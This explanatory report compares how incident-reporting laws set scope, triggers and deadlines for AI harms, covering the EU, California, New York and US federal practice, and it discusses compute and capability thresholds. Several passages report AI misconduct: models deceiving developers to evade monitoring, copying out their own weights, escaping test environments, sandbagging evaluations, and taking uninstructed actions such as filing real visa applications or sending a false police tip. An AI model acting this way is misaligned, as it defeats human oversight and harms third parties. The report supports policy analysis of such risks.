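# Thresholds for AI incident reporting: capability, exposure and harm

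## What a reporting threshold does

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority, or another body that keeps such records, when an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug makers have had similar duties for decades, but such duties are new for AI. The best known are in the European Union's 2024 AI Act and in SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful ("frontier") models. Any such law needs thresholds, which are tests that determine which companies must report and which events they must report. Much of the dispute is over whether those tests should measure the power of the model, the number of people it reaches, or the damage it has done or nearly done.

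### Why report incidents at all

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, reports should warn authorities early about harmful patterns, let them order corrective measures in time, hold providers to account, and build public trust by making the systems less opaque. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) puts more weight on learning, because a company or government that knows what went wrong elsewhere can keep it from happening again. A report comes too late to prevent the event it describes, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that it can limit further harm, reveal weak controls and guide repairs.

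These purposes are hard to serve together. A warning has to be quick and can be incomplete. Learning requires many candid reports, while accountability requires an established harm and a party to answer for it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries in the United States and finds that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. American aviation addressed this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its confidential reporting system. That system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied the model, but only 23 of some 800 companies joined. Mandatory reporting has also had success. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 analysis by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report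 cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by about 10% on average.

The main reason not to require a report of everything is volume. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. The European Commission describes the limit to serious incidents as a filter, without which authorities would receive a stream of reports that call for no action. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry association of large AI developers, adds that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warning signs voluntarily. Its members have an interest in saying this because a broad duty would fall on them, but the worry about overload is also common outside the industry.

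A threshold can also exclude too many incidents, sometimes because of a few words in the law. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then gave no notice even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. In the states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to Kesari's figures.

### Three separate decisions

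People speak of "the threshold" for incident reporting as if there were one. A rule in fact has to settle three things.

The scope threshold determines which developers, models or systems the reporting duty covers. It might include every developer that has trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, or every service with more than a certain number of users. The reporting trigger determines which events a covered developer must report, such as a death or the theft of a model. The deadline sets how soon the report must arrive.

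Changing one reporting threshold doesn't change the others. Suppose a law covers only the largest developers and requires a report only after someone has been hurt. If legislators halve the size at which the law applies, it covers more companies, but none of them has to report near misses. If legislators instead require reports of near misses, the large developers report more, but the small ones still report nothing, even when their users are hurt. People arguing about AI reporting often confuse these thresholds, responding to a complaint about missed events by discussing which companies are covered.

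Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as the European Commission explains them, a provider must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a similar sliding scale that starts at 24 hours for the worst events. A provider may not know within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. The Commission therefore allows a provider to submit an incomplete first report and send the rest later.

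A reporting duty needs more than a well-chosen trigger and deadline to work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into four linked parts: a body to receive the report, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions in the instruments it examined stated both a time limit and a consequence. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a trigger also depends on agreed definitions and on data that somebody holds. A developer may see its model help a user with a weapon but never learn whether anyone was hurt. If the trigger requires an injury, that developer has nothing to report.

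### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, harm

The vocabulary for comparing thresholds comes largely from the study of natural disasters and industrial accidents. A hazard is a property or condition that could cause harm, such as the toxicity of a chemical. Exposure is which people, systems or decisions the hazard can reach, and for how long. Vulnerability is how badly those exposed are likely to be hurt. *Exposure* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), suggests measuring exposure by counting the people or types of assets in an area. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) covers the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a person or community more susceptible to harm.

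Two typhoons of 2013 show why capability, exposure and harm need separating. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page on the UN's disaster-risk site, compares Lekima, which had peak winds of about 240 kilometres an hour and harmed no one, with Haiyan, which struck within weeks of it, affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. Haiyan was also the stronger storm, at 315 kilometres an hour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exposure. But Haiyan had people in its path, and winds about a third faster do not explain why it affected 11 million people and Lekima none.

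Capability is the closest AI equivalent of wind speed. It is what a model can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it that way. For example, a model's tested ability to write working attack code is a hazard. Exposure depends on who can use the model, what software it can operate and which decisions people let it make. Vulnerability differs among those the model reaches. Wrong dosage advice that is only a nuisance to a pharmacist can endanger a patient alone at home.

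Harm itself divides into harm that has happened and harm that might have. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), build their definitions on that line. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms that qualify are:

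- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" one of these. So a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, is an AI hazard and not an AI incident. The OECD's term is broader than the ordinary word "hazard" because it covers events as well as properties of things.

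Unlike the OECD, Wei and Heim call both near misses and harmful events "incidents". In their account, a hazard becomes a "situation" through exposure to an outside environment, and a situation may then lead to a near miss or a harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the border between a near miss and an incident as an open question. For example, if an AI agent deletes a company's database and an engineer restores it within the hour, one person could count the lost time as a harm while another calls the event a near miss.

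### The arithmetic of expected harm

A simple identity connects these terms:

**expected harm = exposure × probability of harm per unit of exposure × severity**

The unit of exposure can be a user, a year of use, a query or a connected machine, as long as the probability refers to the same unit. Severity is the average damage when harm occurs. With these definitions, the equation is true by arithmetic, even when harms occur in clusters. If a system threatens several groups or could cause several kinds of damage, the total is the sum of the products for each. For AI, the values used in the equation are often guesses.

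The disaster literature expresses a similar relation as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where vulnerability raises the probability of harm, its severity, or both. Perset and Aranda use a shorter formula in which risk depends only on probability and severity. They give the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area. Their formula has no separate term for the number of people nearby, which an exposure factor would make explicit.

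Capability affects both the probability and the severity of harm. A model that can plan a sophisticated cyberattack raises severity because it makes worse outcomes possible. Greater capability can raise or lower probability, because a more capable model succeeds at more harmful requests but makes fewer mistakes in ordinary work. Capability does not determine exposure, since the same model can run on a closed test server or in an app on every phone. It can increase exposure, though, because better models attract more users, and an AI agent capable enough to get out of its test environment can reach systems that nobody meant to connect it to. Even so, a regulator can't tell from a test score how many people or systems a model can reach.

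When exposure is large, even a tiny rate can mean a large number of people. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. At the same rate, a group of a thousand testers would include, on average, less than one such person. These risk factors are signs of vulnerability, not harms caused by the chatbot.

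### Two invented models

Suppose one developer lets only 100 vetted testers use a highly capable model, A, and another offers a weaker model, B, to 100 million people. All figures below are invented.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested capability | High | Lower | A |
| Exposure (users over a year) | 100 | 100 million | B |
| Probability of harm per user per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | A |
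| Severity (damage per harmful event) | $10 billion | $200,000 | A |
| Expected harmful events per year | 0.01 | 1,000 | B |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $200 million | B |
| Chance of an event above $1 billion in a year | About 1% | None | A |

A regulator will worry more about model A if it ranks models by capability or the chance of a catastrophe, and more about model B if it ranks them by users, harmful events or expected damage. Model A harms nobody in 99 years out of 100, and in those years a regulator that waits for realised harm will hear only about B. If the law requires a report only when a single event causes at least $1 billion of damage, B will never trigger one, even though it causes $200 million of damage every year.

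The ranking by expected harm is also sensitive to A's assumed probability of harm. If that probability were 2 in 10,000 instead of 1, the two models would tie, and anything higher would put A ahead. Nobody could tell these cases apart by watching the testers. Even if the true rate were as high as 3 in 100, three hundred times the assumed rate, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no harmful events in a year with 100 testers. For B, a thousand events a year would give a fairly precise estimate of the rate. Evidence about harm therefore accumulates where exposure is large, so there is least of it for the model that could do the most damage in a single event.

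If the first developer admitted 10,000 testers instead of 100 and the other figures stayed the same, expected harm would rise a hundredfold, to $10 billion a year, but the capability score would not change.

### The positions to compare

There are four competing proposals for what a reporting threshold should be based on. Some people favor capability, and would select developers by what their models can do or by training compute as a stand-in. They argue that the most capable models cause the worst outcomes and that tests can identify those models before release. Others favor exposure, meaning who and what a system can reach, because a hazard does no harm if it reaches nobody. A third group would require reports only after harm has occurred, which limits the number of reports and gives investigators something definite to examine. Their opponents would also require reports of near misses,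 because a report made after a catastrophe comes too late to serve as a warning.

Capability and exposure mostly determine who must report, while realised harm and near misses mostly determine what they must report. Exposure can also serve as a trigger. Gomez and colleagues note, for example, that DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, treats an IT failure as more serious when it affects more than 100,000 clients. Deciding who must report does not settle what they must report. A law could select developers by capability but require a report only after a death, or select them by their number of users and require a report for every near miss.

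## Who must report and what counts under current laws

Current laws mix these bases. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to identify the developers of the most powerful models, and for most kinds of event they require a report only after harm has occurred. The EU also requires reports on AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, regardless of training compute. In October 2026 three US federal agencies published a voluntary definition of an incident that does not require harm.

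### The European Union's two duties

The AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models, which are models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

The high-risk duty depends on what a system is for. The Act lists uses such as screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness, marking exams and controlling borders. It also covers AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. A start-up that sells a CV-screening tool to a single employer therefore has to report serious incidents, while a company whose chatbot has 100 million users does not have to under these rules unless it offers the chatbot for one of the listed uses.

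Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list does not include near misses. Most of its items are narrower than their counterparts in the OECD's definition, because harm must be serious and a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A breach of fundamental rights does not have to be serious or irreversible to count. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity could therefore qualify, even though it causes no physical harm.

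Under Article 73, the provider, usually the company that built the system, must report to the national regulator for product rules (the "market surveillance authority") in the country where the incident happened. It must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than the 15-, 10- or 2-day limit given earlier. The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Makers of medical devices already report accidents under other EU rules, so under Article 73 they must report only breaches of fundamental rights.

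The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 is in another chapter of the Act, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 for consultation in September 2025.

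Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses what the Act calls systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic operations performed. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

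The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is also a criterion, but the annex sets no threshold for it. A developer can therefore come under the EU's rules because of exposure, but only if the Commission designates its model.

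Article 55 requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, "without undue delay". The numbers come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that developers can sign to show that they comply. Its deadlines for a first report are:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
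- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day item goes beyond Article 3(49), because a signatory must report stolen weights even if nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone. The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers who ignore it a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

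### Which developers California covers

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore comes under the EU's presumption but not under SB 53. SB 53's count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. If the original training took 9 × 10^25 operations, another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold.

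Under the act, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. But only incidents involving a "frontier model" are reportable, and the act defines that as a model that "was trained" with more than that amount of compute. If a model deceived its developer a tenth of the way through training, the developer could argue that no frontier model existed yet.

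A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

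California's act requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, but sets fines only for large developers that fail to do so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The bill was originally stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also excluded models below the compute threshold. The California Legislature accepted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then require further legislation. For now,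 SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with such models.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Weights:** "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever holds them can run the model.
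- **Catastrophe:** "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The act does not define loss of control.
- **Deception:** a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions that the act goes on to specify.

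A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

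The threshold applies to a single incident, so harms from separate events are not added together. A thousand unconnected losses of $2 million each would total $2 billion without meeting it. The act also excludes falls in a company's share value, lawful activity of the federal government, and risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

The catastrophe clause is less clear about how much harm must occur before a developer has to report. On a strict reading, the developer must report only once the toll has passed 50 people or $1 billion. On a looser one, the developer must also report a smaller harm if it came from a danger that could foreseeably have caused harm on that scale. The word "materialization" favors the strict reading because the act defines the risk by its outcome, and the risk has not fully materialized until that outcome occurs.

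Summaries of SB 53 often get the role of property damage wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, describes the loss-of-control clause as covering "injury or major property damage". In the statute, both that clause and the weights clause require death or bodily injury. Property damage matters under either clause only if the event also qualifies as a catastrophe, which for property damage means more than $1 billion. The same summary lists the size of the harm and its three causes as four alternatives, which would make the definition of a catastrophe far broader than it is.

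Part of the confusion probably comes from SB 53, which defines "critical safety incident" twice. The other definition is in California's *Labor Code section 1107*, which protects whistleblowers. In that definition, "damage to, or loss of, property" does count in the weights clause. It also covers all foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks), regardless of how much compute was used to train them. But the Labor Code uses the term only to identify which employees the whistleblower rules protect, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents, so it doesn't widen what a developer has to report.

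If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft to California, but a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must tell the AI Office within five days. An earlier draft of SB 53 was also broader on this point. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the amendments narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

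### Deception without injury

The deception clause is the only part of California's definition that can apply before anyone is hurt. The model has to deceive its developer, not just a customer, with the purpose or effect of subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that openly ignored an instruction to stop would be hard to fit under this wording. The model's behavior also has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies here too, but to predicted harm.

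The clause also has an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers run these evaluations to find out whether a model will deceive them. Without the exception, each test that elicited deception could become a reportable incident, and a developer could avoid having to report by not testing. As worded, the exception does not apply if a model deceives its developer during a test designed for another purpose, such as measuring its coding ability.

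The developer is the first to judge whether a hidden action was deception or a mistake, and whether it shows a materially higher chance of a disaster that has not happened. Two honest companies could disagree about the same log. A death is much easier to recognise, which is a practical advantage of the clauses that require one.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office includes the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend the report later.

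The duty has been in force since January 1, 2026. Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will have to rely on an anonymised annual summary, which Cal OES must produce from January 1, 2027.

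### New York's shorter clock

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators passed a different version in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It set the threshold for critical harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

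Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that legislators then introduced on January 6, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill repealed the earlier text and adopted California's definitions almost word for word, including the 10^26 operations, the $500 million revenue test and the four kinds of critical safety incident. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large developers face these penalties.

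New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. California gives 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Suppose a developer's engineers notice odd log entries on March 1, have grounds for a reasonable belief by March 4 and confirm the incident on March 12. New York's deadline is March 7. California's is March 19 if a reasonable belief counts as discovery, or March 27 if only confirmation does. New York has the same 24-hour rule as California when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

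None of these deadlines starts to run until the developer is aware of the event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that a model from the AI company Anthropic sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Whether or not the event was legally reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the time between detection and notice, but not the two months before anyone at the company knew.

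New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and share the office's running costs. Pozza and colleagues point out that the office can write its own rules, which lets New York settle unclear terms without new legislation. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer each year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

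### The federal process in the United States

Federal reporting took shape within about a week in October 2026. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The model couldn't load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real one on a State Department website. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then demanded that companies report incidents with their models immediately and fix any damage promptly. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for doing so.

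That demand came in a White House statement, not an act of Congress. "Immediately" is hard to apply without a definition of the events it covers. The task force is also interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety rules, so its eventual list could be much longer than California's.

On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the most detailed federal text so far, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. NIST wrote them with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

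The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether those limits define the task or protect human oversight. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists examples from the document, such as moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. An event can qualify even if nobody is hurt and the agent deceives no one. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

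"Uninstructed" in that definition means that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to do what it did. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident. On the day of an incident, a company may not know whether the model departed from its task on its own or was tricked, so it has to investigate before it can classify the event.

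The practices cover organisations according to what they do, chiefly training or evaluating agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They ask those organisations to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, to meet existing legal duties, and then to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST's AI center and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. A law-firm article in the National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. It is too early to test that prediction, which depends on courts and insurers.

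According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its main guide to handling computer security incidents. One part of the revised guide would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also plans to study what AI-specific reporting requires.

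State law could give federal guidance more force. California and New York each allow their reporting office to designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but it breaks state law if it fails to do so. In New York, the developer must also send the state a copy of each report. The October practices seem unlikely to be designated because they leave sharing control incidents voluntary, but a mandatory process from the White House task force could qualify.

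### The rules side by side

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope threshold** | Listed uses, and safety components of regulated products | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or Commission designation, which can weigh reach | More than 10^26 operations; fines only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California, for models with a link to New York | Organisations that train or evaluate AI agents |
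| **Reporting trigger** | Serious incident: death, serious harm, irreversible infrastructure disruption or rights breach | Serious incident; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Injury or death from loss of control or weights access; catastrophe; deception of the developer | Same as California | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise controls; near misses too |
| **Injury or damage always needed?** | No, a rights breach is enough | No, a rights breach is enough, or under the Code a cybersecurity breach | No, but only because of the deception clause | Same as California | No |
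| **Deadline** | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Voluntary |
| **Recipient** | National market surveillance authority | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | NIST and NSA centers |
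| **Applies from** | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Published October 16, 2026 |

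## Thresholds set by computing power and tested capability

Legislators use training compute to select developers mostly because regulators can't test every model in the world for dangerous abilities. A regulator looking for the few that could cause a catastrophe needs an easy way to decide which models to examine.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) make this argument in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, reaches much the same conclusion. Both start from scaling laws, the observed relationships between training compute and a model's error rate. Using more compute to train a larger model on more data lowers the error rate fairly steadily, and models with lower error rates tend to be better at practical tasks, including dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler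 add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures have greater consequences.

Compute is also known early. Companies plan a large training run in detail before they pay for it, so a regulator can require strong security before there is a model to steal. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model, if the training method is the same. Capability thresholds are easier to evade, because a developer could train a model to score badly on a particular test while leaving its other abilities intact. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can check the compute a developer reports without seeing its model or data.

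Finally, a compute threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Even at half those 2024 prices, most universities and start-ups would stay below both thresholds.

Neither work treats compute as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy", because compute is only loosely related to error, error to capability, and capability to risk. They want regulators to use it as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would have to notify the government, test its model and assess the risks, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a screening level before ordering a full risk assessment.

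This answers the complaint that compute thresholds burden harmless models, since later tests can clear those models. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model that falls below the threshold never reaches the later tests.

### Counting the operations

In a "dense" model, every parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) takes part in processing every piece of text. The usual estimate for such a model is:

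**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but 38% of California's. To reach California's 10^26 with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

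Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Multiplying by all the parameters would wrongly give 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both.

Another method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a 2020 chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 such chips, or about 132,000 if they averaged 40% of full speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A cloud company can calculate this from its billing records.

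People also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They argue that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute, and that downstream companies fine-tune models too often for anyone to keep recounting. The EU and California include the developer's later training, and the EU also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. This broader approach has held up better, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems, and a count of pre-training alone would leave that out.

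### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI's list, which uses data up to mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations. Another 22 might belong on it. Only two of the 33 have a numerical estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Several others have no estimate because their developers disclosed too little.

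The number of models above these thresholds is rising quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10^25. These figures are extrapolations, but if they are roughly right, a threshold that covered one or two models when California's legislators were debating SB 53 will cover dozens within a few years of the bill's passage.

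The uncertainty in Epoch's list also shows that outsiders can't always check compute accurately. When a developer keeps its figures secret, Epoch often has to infer compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. A regulator that can demand records from a cloud company will get more accurate figures, but journalists and researchers don't have that power.

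### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of tested dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra measures. Several large developers set such thresholds for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open new routes. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and, for a Critical model, during development as well.

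Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons follow a similar division. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

The two companies use these levels to choose safeguards, but a legislature could also use them as a scope threshold, for example by requiring incident reports from any developer with a model rated High. Unlike a compute threshold, this threshold would cover a small model with a dangerous capability and leave out a large harmless one.

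Capability is hard to measure. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, a test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Scores change with the wording of a prompt, and they rise if the test questions were in the training data. Evaluators have no standard method, so two honest teams could put the same model on different sides of a threshold. A developer that wants to avoid the law could choose the method that gives lower scores, or train its model to do badly on the test. Developers would also not know for certain whether the law applied until they had paid for the training. The article therefore recommends using compute to decide which models to test, and capability tests to learn more about their risks.

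### Risk thresholds

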